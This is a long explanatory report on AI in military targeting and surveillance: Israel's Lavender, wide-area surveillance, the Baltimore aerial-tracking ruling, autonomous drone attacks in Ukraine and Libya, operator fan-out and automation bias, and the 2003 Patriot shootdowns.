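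The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told The Guardian that they do not use any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. They called the system in question "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. They also said analysts must examine each target independently, but one of Abraham's sources described spending about 20 seconds on each.

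The denial is hard to reconcile with the Unit 8200 presentation, unless the army had stopped using that tool or used it for something else. Still, RUSI, a British defence think tank, cautions in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that outsiders cannot fully verify the reports without access to the systems. But it concludes that the evidence points to the army using AI more for speed than for accuracy.

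Drone surveillance seems to have contributed less to Lavender's scores than to American signature strikes. Rehak lists drone data among the inputs, but the features that Sariel named come mainly from phones and social contacts. Taylor Kate Woodcock, a legal researcher, describes drones as one of several means of attack at the end of the process. The drone software in the Haaretz documents also generates targets, but by recognising and following things in video. The army said in response to the Haaretz report that the technology is an aid and does not replace human judgement, according to Kikar HaShabbat, an Israeli news site.

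Confusing the two kinds of system can lead to large mistakes about scale. Elbit, which makes the Hermes, has said that 850,000 targets were detected in real time between October 2023 and the end of 2025. Woodcock infers from this that Israel may have targeted half or more of Gaza's population and infrastructure. That does not follow if the figure is a count of detections, since one truck seen on ten days could be counted ten times.

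### Whether longer watching clears people

Supporters of wide-area surveillance argue that it protects civilians. BAE Systems, which sells such cameras, claims that they have made responses to threats more precise and so can reduce civilian casualties. The company has an interest in saying so and offers no figures, but the argument is reasonable. A man digging beside a road at night looks like someone planting a bomb, and an analyst who saw only the first ten minutes could not tell otherwise. If a longer recording shows him returning every evening to open an irrigation channel, the suspicion should disappear.

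In the base-rate example, suppose analysts gave the 1,098 flagged people a second test, as accurate as the first and with unrelated errors. It would flag about 98 fighters and 10 others, raising the share of correct flags from 9 to 91 percent.

It is difficult to find pieces of evidence whose errors are unrelated. A man flagged for visiting his brother, a commander, will probably visit him again next week. More video of the visits makes the pattern look firmer but doesn't show why he goes. A call from someone who knows the family would be more useful than another month of video.

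Longer watching also gives an innocent person more chances to look suspicious. If ordinary life produces a suspicious-looking event on one day in a hundred, a person watched for 30 days has a 26 percent chance of at least one. An analyst who saves those events and discards the uneventful days will eventually have a thicker file on nearly everyone. Longer watching can clear people only if analysts decide beforehand what would count against their suspicion and look for that too.

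### Life under constant watch

Surveillance can do harm even if no strike follows. Hijazi (2026) writes in *Israel's Quadcopter Drones Have Become a Weapon of Everyday Killing in Gaza* that the drones can reach every space on land and in the water. People who know that software may be judging their contacts have a reason to avoid a funeral or stop calling a relative. Even then, they cannot reliably protect themselves, because they do not know which habits raise their score.

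Human Rights Watch argues that reducing people to data points may make it easier to decide to harm them. It also objects that Israel used data from years of prewar surveillance in Gaza to inform military action during the war. A person who gave a phone company an address in 2019 could not have anticipated that use.

Stored data can also leak. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found what appeared to be operational data in the source code of the Israeli army's public evacuation website. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks and listed the surnames of the largest extended families in each, along with population figures that matched a ten-year-old census. The army had apparently published it by mistake.

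The US Department of Homeland Security flew drones over protests after the police killing of George Floyd in 2020, according to Reason's *Appeals Court Rules Aerial Police Tracking of Citizens Violates Fourth Amendment*. That same year, Baltimore ran its six-month trial with crewed planes.

### The Baltimore ruling

Baltimore's planes were meant to help solve murders, shootings, armed robberies and carjackings. They flew only by day, for an estimated 12 hours, and covered about 90 percent of the city. When detectives asked about a crime, the contractor's analysts traced where the people and vehicles at the scene had been before it and where they went afterwards. The analysts could then trace anyone those people had met.

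The city said it would keep unused images for 45 days. An outside audit found that for the first three months the contractor kept everything indefinitely. After that, if police requested images from a particular day and the planes had relevant ones, all of that day's images were kept. By the end, the archive held about 6.7 million images. Police could reuse images from one investigation in another.

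Community activists, including Bridgeford, sued under the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans from unreasonable searches. A lower court sided with the city, reasoning that the images showed only anonymous dots and that gaps at night prevented tracking over several days. In June 2021 the appeals court reversed that decision 8 to 7, as ABA Journal's *Spy plane surveillance violates Fourth Amendment, en banc appeals court rules* reported.

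A majority of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit accepted that police may follow someone for a short time in public without a warrant. But it held that a record of everyone's movements is different, because police can use it to deduce habits and associations that no single trip reveals. Gaps in the record did not prevent such deductions, since people mostly go home at night. The court concluded that accessing the data was a search, and that running the programme without a warrant violated the Constitution.

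By then the planes had stopped flying, after mixed results, and the city had deleted about 86 percent of the images. It kept the rest for about 200 cases, partly so that defence lawyers could use them too. A recording can clear a suspect by placing them across town at the time of a shooting.

The majority's reasoning did not depend on having a pilot on board, so a police drone with the same camera would presumably need a warrant too. But the decision binds courts in only five states, and it does not restrict what an American Reaper films over a foreign town.

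## How a target is chosen and attacked

When an officer is sure that a certain truck carries ammunition, a person or a program must still pick it out from other trucks nearby, and then one of them must fly the weapon to it. With small attack drones, people and software share these two tasks in four main ways.

| Arrangement | Who identifies the target | Last human decision | What can change afterwards | Can anyone call off the attack? |
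|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand steering: a person steers to impact | The pilot, from live video | The last movement of the stick, about a second before impact | Very little | Yes, until the link fails |
| Terminal guidance: a person selects the target and software completes the approach | The pilot, from live video | The lock, often several hundred metres out | People can arrive, and the software can slip onto another object | Only while the link holds and someone is watching |
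| Area search: a person sets an area and a class of object, and software selects | Software on the drone | Launch, or the last order before contact ends | Anything in the area, including who is there | Not if the drone has no link |
| Software nomination: software proposes and a person approves | Software first, then whoever checks its proposal | The approval, unless a pilot flies the weapon | More, the longer the weapon takes to arrive | That depends on the weapon |

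A pilot steering the drone by hand watches the target on a screen and can swerve away if a child appears beside it. If the control link breaks, the drone usually misses and is wasted, but the people at the target may be spared. Some pilots control the drone through a fibre-optic cable that it trails behind it. An enemy cannot jam the cable, but its weight means the drone can carry less explosive.

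Area search is older than modern AI. Israel developed the Harpy in the 1980s to circle for up to nine hours and dive onto any air-defence radar that switches on below. The International Committee of the Red Cross explained in a 2021 statement, included in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, that the user of such a weapon does not choose the specific target or the precise time or place of the attack, only a general profile of the things to hit. A radar signal is a fairly safe profile because, as the drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn put it, a child in the street has no high-powered radar in their backpack. Profiles based on camera images are much less safe, since an army truck and a farmer's truck can look the same from the air.

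Software nomination is only the start of an attack, which can also include human approval and terminal guidance. The Russian company ZALA sells reconnaissance drones whose software marks objects of interest in the video, as Maven's does. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, people at a ground station then select the target and send its coordinates and picture to a second drone, the Lancet, which attacks it. A Lancet operator described switching on an AI feature for the final approach.

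The arrangement can also change in flight. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes an operator who guides a drone to a target's area and then loses contact, after which the drone searches for the target by itself. The pilot planned to choose a target by eye, but because of jamming the drone searches an area instead. The expert also warns that a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own could go wrong on the way and endanger civilians or friendly troops.

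### How software holds a target

In a field outside Kyiv, a test pilot steered a drone without explosives towards a car that a colleague was driving. The pilot selected the car on the screen and let go of the stick when a red flash showed that the software had locked on. The drone then flew itself to the car. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports that the maker, The Fourth Law, designed the software to take over for the last 500 metres. Dozens of Ukrainian units use this model, and the company says that people always select the target.

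The simplest locks follow a patch of the image that stands out from its surroundings. Russia's cheap plywood drone, the Molniya, has a basic lock that, according to CSIS, follows contrast and movement without classifying the target. The software therefore cannot detect that the lock has slipped from a truck to a tractor. If the link to the operator breaks, the drone flies on to whatever it is following. Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, and every mass-produced version has some function of this kind, so terminal guidance is now an ordinary feature of cheap weapons.

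Better software also recognises the object it is following, which helps when a vehicle drives through shadow or under trees. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of The Fourth Law, told the Kyiv Independent (*AI drones in Ukraine*) that in preliminary results, one brigade's hit rate had risen from 20 to 80 percent with the product his company sells. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the same newspaper that the software can tell a tank from a person, but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. With terminal guidance, the pilot has to make those distinctions before locking on to the target.

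Moving targets have been difficult to hit. An earlier article in Euromaidan Press said that Ukraine's AI drones could not reliably hit them. In a state trial in September 2026, drones had to fly two kilometres, lock onto a moving ground target from more than 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Each company had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. RBC-Ukraine reports that six of the seven companies passed.

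That is a good result, though two hits in three is an easy standard to meet, since a product that hits half the time would pass half the time. But if all seven products were that mediocre, six or more would pass in only about one in 16 such trials, so at least some are probably much better. The organisers also said that hits with automatic guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, which must be partly because many more drones now have it. None of these numbers measures whether the pilots locked onto the right targets.

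### Twenty seconds between approval and impact

Suppose a drone flies at 25 metres a second and its pilot locks it onto a parked army truck from 500 metres away. The drone will reach the truck in 20 seconds. Suppose also that its video is 1,000 pixels wide and shows a scene as wide as the drone's distance from the truck. At 500 metres, each pixel then covers half a metre. These figures are invented but not unusual.

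| Seconds after the lock | Distance to the truck | What happens | What the pilot can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 m | The pilot sees nobody near the truck and locks on | Choose another target, or none |
| 8 | 300 m | A woman leaves a house 17 metres from the truck and walks towards it. On the screen she is less than two pixels wide | Call off the attack, but probably does not notice her |
| 12 | 200 m | She is two or three pixels wide, and the movement catches the pilot's eye | Call off the attack |
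| 14 | 150 m | The pilot realises that the movement is a person | Call off the attack |
| 16 | 100 m | The link fails | Nothing |
| 20 | 0 m | The drone hits the truck as she reaches it | Nothing |

The pilot correctly identified the truck as a military target, and nobody was near it when the attack was approved. The woman survives only if the pilot sees the movement, understands it and breaks the lock within about four seconds. If the pilot has already turned to the next drone, or the link fails four seconds earlier, she will die.

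Links often fail late in an attack, because of jamming or the drone's own movements. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now studies lessons learned for a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider, in remarks carried by the Bulgarian news site Dnes, that steep dives and sharp manoeuvres sometimes cut the Hornet attack drone's satellite connection. A target lock that survives the loss of the link is therefore valuable. But the pilot may no longer be able to see the picture or act on it in the last seconds, when it is finally sharp enough to show a person.

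With hand steering, the pilot in the example would have lost the drone at 100 metres, and it would probably have missed the truck. With area search, nobody would have seen the woman. With software nomination, the result would depend on the delay between approval and the weapon's arrival. In 20 seconds, a person walks 28 metres and a car at 15 metres a second covers 300. A pilot can check 28 metres at a glance, and perhaps 300. If the weapon arrives ten minutes after an officer approves the nomination, someone could walk there from 840 metres away or drive from nine kilometres. No check at the moment of approval can cover that distance, so the weapon's own operator would have to look again.

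Some developers want to greatly lengthen the gap between a person's choice of target and the strike. In a Ukrainian trial, a V-BAT reconnaissance drone photographed a parked car from every side and sent the pictures to a cheap attack drone, which used them to find the car. Light rain blurred the attack drone's camera, and it flew off course for about 20 minutes. The operators did not intervene, and it eventually found the car. The Kyiv Independent says this method would extend terminal guidance to 100 kilometres or more. At 25 metres a second, a flight of that length takes over an hour. A person would still have chosen the target from photographs, but the scene might have changed by the time the drone arrived.

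Nobody can call back an artillery shell either. Some experts go further and argue that weapons should be required to carry AI, because shells and unguided bombs cannot detect what they are about to hit. This argument has some merit, since software that can recognise a person could in principle break off an attack when one appears, and recognising a person is easier than telling a soldier from a civilian. But soldiers are usually near the vehicles an army wants to destroy, and often they are the target. An army that used such a rule would have to call off many attacks, so it would probably apply the rule only where it expected civilians.

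### The attack in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. It failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48.

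In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) reported for The New York Times that the drone had no human pilot. Operators had programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station. Experts and military officials said that once it got close, it chose its exact target, most likely the propane tanks, because its makers had trained it to recognise and strike such tanks.

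These conclusions come from Ukrainian military commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined wreckage from this attack and others in the city. The drones carried cameras but had no antennas through which an operator could steer them. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, and none of them was transmitting. Inside the drones, investigators found Jetson Orin modules, small computers that the American company Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars. The computer's contents were not encrypted, and Ukrainian officials said they could read the terrain images that kept the drone on course and code listing the kinds of object it was meant to attack.

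The missing antenna and the radio silence make a remote pilot very unlikely, but they do not show that software chose the target, because a drone that flies to stored coordinates needs no antenna either. The terrain images show how the drone navigated. The code is the only direct evidence of how the target was chosen, and the public has only the officials' description of it.

Reporters photographed Nvidia modules, and Nvidia confirmed what they were, but the modules came from two other drones that had failed to explode. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, notes that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three. Bondar, who works outside the Ukrainian government, called the Nvidia module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI, a narrower claim than saying that software selected a target on 6 July. Russia has not publicly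 acknowledged the incident, according to Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*. Ukraine has an obvious interest in publicising such a case, but Ukrainian investigators had found the same combination of camera, computer and no antenna in earlier wreckage, and no other explanation fits that combination as well.

By the investigators' account, the software did not select the three people who died. It was looking for propane tanks, and the drone never reached them. The Insider also reports that the drone failed to get around an apartment building near the petrol station. This was a navigation failure, and a drone with no ability to recognise objects could have hit the same building. The code shows what the software would have attacked, but it may not have identified a tank by then if the building blocked the camera's view.

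People did most of the target selection. They chose a petrol station in a city and decided that propane tanks should be hit. Local air defence officials say that Russia has been aiming at pumps and tanks at petrol stations, as well as military recruitment centres, in its trials of these drones. If the navigation had worked, the drone might have blown up a propane tank and killed more people. Better recognition software would have made this attack more effective without making it any safer for civilians.

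The lack of a link mattered because no pilot could watch live video or change the aircraft's course after launch. A pilot with a link might have seen the building in time and flown over it. The pilot might also have seen the people below and either turned away or continued.

Whether this counts as full autonomy depends on what we call the target. If the petrol station was the target, people selected it and the software only chose where on it to strike, which is close to terminal guidance with a very early lock. If the tank was the target, the operators set a small area and a class of object, and the drone carried out an area search. The second description seems better, because the station may have had several tanks and no person picked one. But the drone searched only one address, which is very different from roaming a city in search of people. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv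 Aviation Institute, described it to Kramer as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects".

Bondar said these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with self-targeting AI. CSIS had already written of civilian casualties from an earlier Russian drone, the V2U. Both statements can be true, because "casualties" can mean wounded people and a reported case is not necessarily documented.

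### The V2U

The V2U is a propeller-driven attack drone with a warhead of about three kilograms. Russia's first known use of it in combat was in February 2025, in Ukraine's Sumy region. By mid-May Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) reports that Ukrainian military intelligence, which has taken examples apart, said the drone's key feature was its ability to search for and select targets with AI. Its computer is built around the same Nvidia module as the Zaporizhzhia drones.

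That May, according to the Ukrainian radio and drone expert Serhii Beskrestnov, seven V2Us attacked the village of Velykyi Burluk. They apparently detected a cluster of vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a nearby market, formed a circle and then dived. The drones' wings carried different colours, which Beskrestnov thought helped them recognise one another. CSIS says the drones departed from a planned mission and treats the attack as evidence that they selected targets on their own and even decided as a group.

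The May incident does not prove that the V2U searched an area for targets on its own, because a person may have been watching the video and choosing the targets. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports that an operator can also fly the V2U by hand over a mobile phone network, and CSIS says that examples intercepted in June and July 2025 still contained modems for this. Examples intercepted in October and November are much better evidence of area search because they had no modem or any other means of communication.

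John Hardie, who wrote the Long War Journal article, was more cautious. He wrote that if the targets were civilian and the drones did find them by themselves, the software may be unable to distinguish some civilian objects from military ones, or its programmers may have programmed it to attack civilian vehicles because troops on both sides drive them. More training data could reduce the first problem but not the second, since the software would be working as programmed.

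CSIS says that the V2U reportedly runs YOLOv5, a widely available detection network, and that it picks out vehicles and people by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification". This is puzzling, because YOLOv5 normally assigns a category to each object it detects. If the software does use categories, investigators who can read the list of them could learn a good deal about what Russia meant the V2U to attack.

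### Libya in 2020

Many articles date the first autonomous attack on people to March 2020, during Libya's civil war, based on a report that a United Nations panel of experts published a year later. The panel wrote that forces of the government in Tripoli "hunted down" retreating troops and supply convoys with drones or with "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target. It added that these weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

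The report does not say outright that a Kargu-2 selected and killed anyone without human involvement. The word "or" leaves it unclear which weapons made which attacks, and a weapon programmed to work without a link may not have been used that way. An article in The Verge, which Rešlová reprints, says that the retreating forces "suffered significant casualties" as a result. In the panel's text, however, those words follow a sentence about air-defence missile systems and seem to describe losses of those systems.

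Experts interpreted the report differently. Kallenborn thought it heavily implied that the weapons had used machine learning to find targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London replied that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously, but that nobody knew whether it had been. He added that long-range missiles and howitzers had been firing in the same battle. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021) reported that the manufacturer, STM, denied the drone had attacked autonomously in Libya. STM's own brochure had advertised machine-learning algorithms for use against vehicles and people.

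Kallenborn also pointed out that a Kargu-2 operating autonomously looks exactly like one under manual control. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators had the hardware and could check for an antenna. The same check would not have shown how the drone in Libya was operating, because the Kargu-2 can run in either mode. Only the drone's records, or someone who was there, could show which mode the operator had chosen.

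### Ukraine's own tests

Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, says he was involved in such an attack. He told New Scientist that in a trial about two years earlier, near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, ten quadcopters flew to a set area and switched to what their makers called Terminator mode, in which the software was to attack whatever it found. From launch onwards, nobody had a link to the drones or a picture from them. Piloted drones went to look afterwards, and he summed up what they saw as a couple of soldiers and one truck. The Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal, which retold the interview, notes that nobody has published video or other direct proof.

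If the account is true, software selected and killed people about two years before the deaths in Zaporizhzhia, though those killed were soldiers in a combat zone. As in Libya, the evidence doesn't establish what killed them, because the inspection found the bodies where a battle was going on, and other weapons could have killed them. The result of ten drones for perhaps three targets is also hard to judge, since nobody saw what the other drones did. Tom's Hardware also mentions Ukrainian quadcopters that killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024, which may well be the same trial.

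Ukraine did not repeat the experiment. 24 Kanal attributes this to rules that in effect reserve the final decision for a person. UNIAN, another Ukrainian outlet, also cites the careful planning needed to send drones to attack anything in an area, and the risk of killing one's own soldiers. Danylo Polozhukho, a major in a Ukrainian drone regiment, said that his unit uses drones that can lock onto targets and fly the last metres alone, but none that select targets without an operator.

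Other Ukrainian attacks come closer to area search. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones in lorries to places near Russian air bases and, by its own count, hit 41 aircraft. Ukraine said that some drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along planned routes, and that their warheads armed automatically when they detected a target. People had chosen the bases and the kind of aircraft in advance. Parked bombers are also unusually easy for software to recognise, because they are large, stay still and look unlike anything civilians own.

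Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, said that Ukraine tested a fully autonomous system in occupied Crimea in 2026, against fuel stores and military equipment. Meduza notes that no deaths from those tests have been reported. The Kyiv Independent had earlier judged that there was no chance Ukraine would soon let its long-range drones select targets, because they spend so long over Russian cities. Ukraine may have got around that objection by confining them to a few military sites.

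Fuel stores in Crimea and propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia look similar on camera. Both are large, fixed and easy to recognise, so neither side needed software that could tell a soldier from a civilian. But a propane tank at a city petrol station is likely to have drivers and neighbours around it, and software trained only to find such tanks would not detect them.

Azhnyuk told NPR that Ukraine would lose if Russia let AI make decisions and Ukraine refused to, because software decides in microseconds and people take minutes, hours or sometimes days. This concern is real in air defence but much weaker for a fuel depot, which cannot move. Kokhanovskyi now works on interceptors for Shahed drones, and even for these, Ukrainian rules require a person to confirm the attack.

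## What a human operator can supervise and catch

Ukrainian rules that require a person to confirm an attack protect people only if that person can give the decision enough attention. Armed forces want each operator to run more aircraft, which leaves less attention for each one. Engineers have a simple formula for how many aircraft one person can manage, but it is harder to estimate how many of the software's mistakes that person will notice.

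### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, named the number of robots that one person can operate at once. The usual formula for it is:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long the operator can leave an aircraft alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring it back to that level. If an aircraft can fly alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of help, the operator can help four others in the meantime, so the fan-out, the number of aircraft one operator can handle, is 5.

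That is a best case. Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, point out that the formula assumes that no two aircraft need help at the same time, that the operator never sits idle while one is in trouble, and that the operator always turns to the right one. In practice aircraft wait, either because the operator is busy with another or because the operator has not noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore add waiting time to the formula:

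fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With 15 seconds of waiting for each interaction, the example becomes 60 ÷ 30 + 1, and the fan-out falls from 5 to 3.

Even without any waiting, five aircraft would be too many for most people. If each needs 15 seconds of help in every 75, they keep the operator busy all the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance dropped significantly once people were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Four aircraft would take up 80 percent of the operator's time, and three would take up 60 percent.

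Better software can raise the fan-out by lengthening neglect time. If each aircraft could fly alone for 120 seconds, the fan-out with waiting would return to 5. Fan-out also depends on the operator's task. Sending an aircraft around a cloud might take 15 seconds, while judging whether a truck at a farm is carrying ammunition might take two minutes. With 60 seconds of neglect time and no waiting, the second task gives a fan-out of 1.5. In practice, an operator who could keep five aircraft flying could check the targets of only one.

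### Twelve people and four simulated aircraft

Cummings and Mitchell measured the waiting in an experiment in which twelve people, nine of them officer cadets or serving officers, each supervised four simulated aircraft with orders to destroy enemy air defences. The aircraft flew themselves. The operator changed routes when threats or targets changed, made sure that weapons were armed and fired on time, and answered questions from a simulated superior. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required a new plan and one with 13.

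Each participant used one of four scheduling displays, with three people on each. The simplest was a table of times. The second showed the same information as a coloured timeline. The third also marked upcoming busy periods and recommended changes to the schedule. The fourth armed and fired the weapons automatically unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

Aircraft waited an average of 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed a problem, compared with 35 seconds when they waited in a queue. Unnoticed problems caused 63 percent of all waiting in the easier session and 72 percent in the harder one. The researchers counted this kind of waiting only when the operator was not working on anything else, so it happened because operators did not know an aircraft needed help, not because they were too busy. For instance, they had forgotten that it was circling over a target or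 heading into a danger area.

When the researchers put the measured waiting times into the formula, the predicted number of aircraft one operator could control (the fan-out) in the harder session fell by 36 percent even with the display that fired automatically, and by up to 67 percent with the others. Users of the display with recommendations lost track of the aircraft because, whenever they had a free moment, they tried to perfect the schedule by following the computer's suggestions, which sometimes solved one conflict and created another.

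Only three people used each display, so the evidence for ranking the four displays is weak. The finding that most of the waiting came from unnoticed problems is stronger, because it is based on all twelve people and appeared in both sessions.

### A hundred robots in a mock town

One person can supervise a much larger number, a swarm of 100 robots of different types, according to *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023). The paper studied the people in command in OFFSET, a DARPA programme that began in 2017 and aimed to let small infantry units use large teams of air and ground robots in cities (DARPA, *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment*, 2021). The last of the programme's six field exercises took place in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, Tennessee.

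The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town with the robots in it. To survey a building, the commander selected the building and the task, and software chose the robots and planned their routes. Adams told Oregon State University that nobody could have driven that many vehicles individually. On the main test days the team had 81 to 93 real vehicles, plus simulated ones, and shifts lasted up to three and a half hours.

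Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and an algorithm used them to estimate workload. Of 12,181 estimates, 3.2 percent counted as overload. The longest overload lasted just over four minutes and occurred while the radio network was failing. Overload usually resulted from having to create several new orders or check which vehicles were available. Adams told IEEE Spectrum that the number of robots may matter less than people had thought.

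This agrees with the formula, since a robot that needs almost no interaction adds almost nothing to the operator's work. The commanders' accounts also support this. One felt "red lined" when they had to pick out simulated drones by hand because the software would have assigned real ones just as readily. Launching a real drone by mistake could have injured the safety crew.

The result comes from only two commanders, both of whom had helped to build the system. They shared command during the largest shift, which had 140 real vehicles. Other people watched for accidents, changed batteries and relayed messages. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes an OFFSET team with five separate roles, in which the swarm commander planned the mission and another person gave the swarm its orders. The workload estimates also lacked a direct measure of visual effort because an eye tracker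 would not fit under the headset. Adams and colleagues instead used values from a model of one person supervising one drone.

The most important qualification for targeting is that the robots did not have to recognise anything difficult. Printed tags, similar to the square codes on posters, represented fighters, civilians and bombs. A camera read each tag, and a table matched it to an icon on the commander's display. Adams and colleagues expect that software with real recognition errors could raise the workload, but they could not say by how much. Live video had been of little use outdoors in earlier exercises because the pictures were poor and the links unreliable.

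In OFFSET, the commander mostly worked from icons. At one point the vehicles' reported positions were at least half a minute out of date, and the team kept giving orders. "We were flying blind," one commander said afterwards. OFFSET is good evidence that a trained person can direct about a hundred robots, but it provides very little evidence about whether that person could check what the robots had found.

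### What the operator knows about each drone

*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) measured awareness directly. Six experienced drone pilots wore a headset that displayed a three-dimensional model of the site while they supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings. The researchers paused each seven-minute session three times, hid the display and asked the pilots questions such as how many drones had stopped and why. The last row of the table multiplies the average per drone by the number of drones.

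| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of the mission's progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Inspection points covered in total | 198 | 382 | about 482 |

With 15 drones, the pilots covered more than twice as much as with 5, but they knew much less about what each drone was doing. A manager who saw only the last row would choose 15. Most of the professional pilots thought 5 was realistic for actual flights, and one said that 15 was only for a simulator.

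Six people are too few for precise figures, and individual results varied widely. The pilots said that with a few drones they adjusted routes and planned ahead, while with 15 they mostly left the autopilot alone and responded to alerts. Relying on alerts can work well for a lost GPS signal, which the software detects, but not for an error it misses, such as a tractor labelled as a military truck.

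### Why people miss a machine's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough, or to miss what the machine does not flag. An analyst might approve a strike on the mislabelled tractor, or overlook a tank because the system drew no box around it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) adds that people may follow the system even when other information contradicts it, and that otherwise knowledgeable users can make obvious errors as a result.

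The habit is partly reasonable. If software is right in 199 of 200 alerts and each check takes one minute, an analyst has to spend more than three hours to find one mistake. Most people would start checking less carefully well before then, and on most days nothing would go wrong.

Operators lose vigilance when their attention drifts during a long watch in which little happens. They lose situation awareness when their picture of events no longer matches reality. Boredom or overload can cause this, so reducing the workload does not always fix it. A glance at another screen can also cause it, because people often miss a change that happens during even a brief interruption to their view, which psychologists call change blindness. An operator who looks away from a parked truck to help a second aircraft may look back and not notice that a bus has stopped beside it.

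Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. An alarm alerts an operator whose attention has drifted, but operators also learn to assume that nothing is wrong when the alarm is silent.

The political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for automation bias. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers varied their descriptions of the adviser, so that some participants believed it was highly competent and others did not.

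In one experiment, people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little about AI tended to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI and the adviser's described competence also made a difference. A short introductory course might therefore leave soldiers more prone to automation bias than no course at all. The experiment does not prove this, because it compared different people instead of following the same people as they learned, and the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake.

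HealthExec's *Experiments suggest AI implementation without AI education ‘leads to increasing human stupidity’* describes an experiment with a more extreme result. In it, 1,500 people had to pick the most likely terrorist from six fictional people. After watching an AI robot choose one of the least likely, 85 percent made the same choice. People who had not seen the robot choose gave more sensible answers. Trained analysts would probably do better, but they also often see the software's answer before forming their own.

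Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* reports that international discussions on military AI increasingly treat automation bias as a core problem.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that can track and classify airborne objects and, in its automatic mode, fire at them without further orders. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets. On 23 March, a battery near the Kuwaiti border classified a British Tornado returning to base as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile, and its pilot died.

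The British inquiry into the first case found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The battery sent the Tornado an electronic request to identify itself and received no valid reply, probably because of a fault in the aircraft's equipment. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a limited picture of the airspace. Their training had focused on recognising generic threats and had spent too little time on the threats they would meet in Iraq or on spotting false alarms.

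Kahn and colleagues use air-defence incidents in the US Army and Navy as one of their three case studies of automation bias, alongside accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot and Boeing and Airbus airliners. The Tornado case fits the description, since trained people acted on a wrong classification that they were in a position to reject. But they did not ignore plain evidence, because the missing reply seemed to confirm the classification. If the object had been a missile, waiting could have killed them, a pressure that an analyst watching a truck from another continent does not face.

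### What a real check needs

The Patriot crew had the formal power to hold fire but lacked most of what they needed to use it well. Someone reviewing targets nominated by an AI also needs enough time, information that does not come from the machine, knowledge of where the machine tends to fail, and the authority to refuse.

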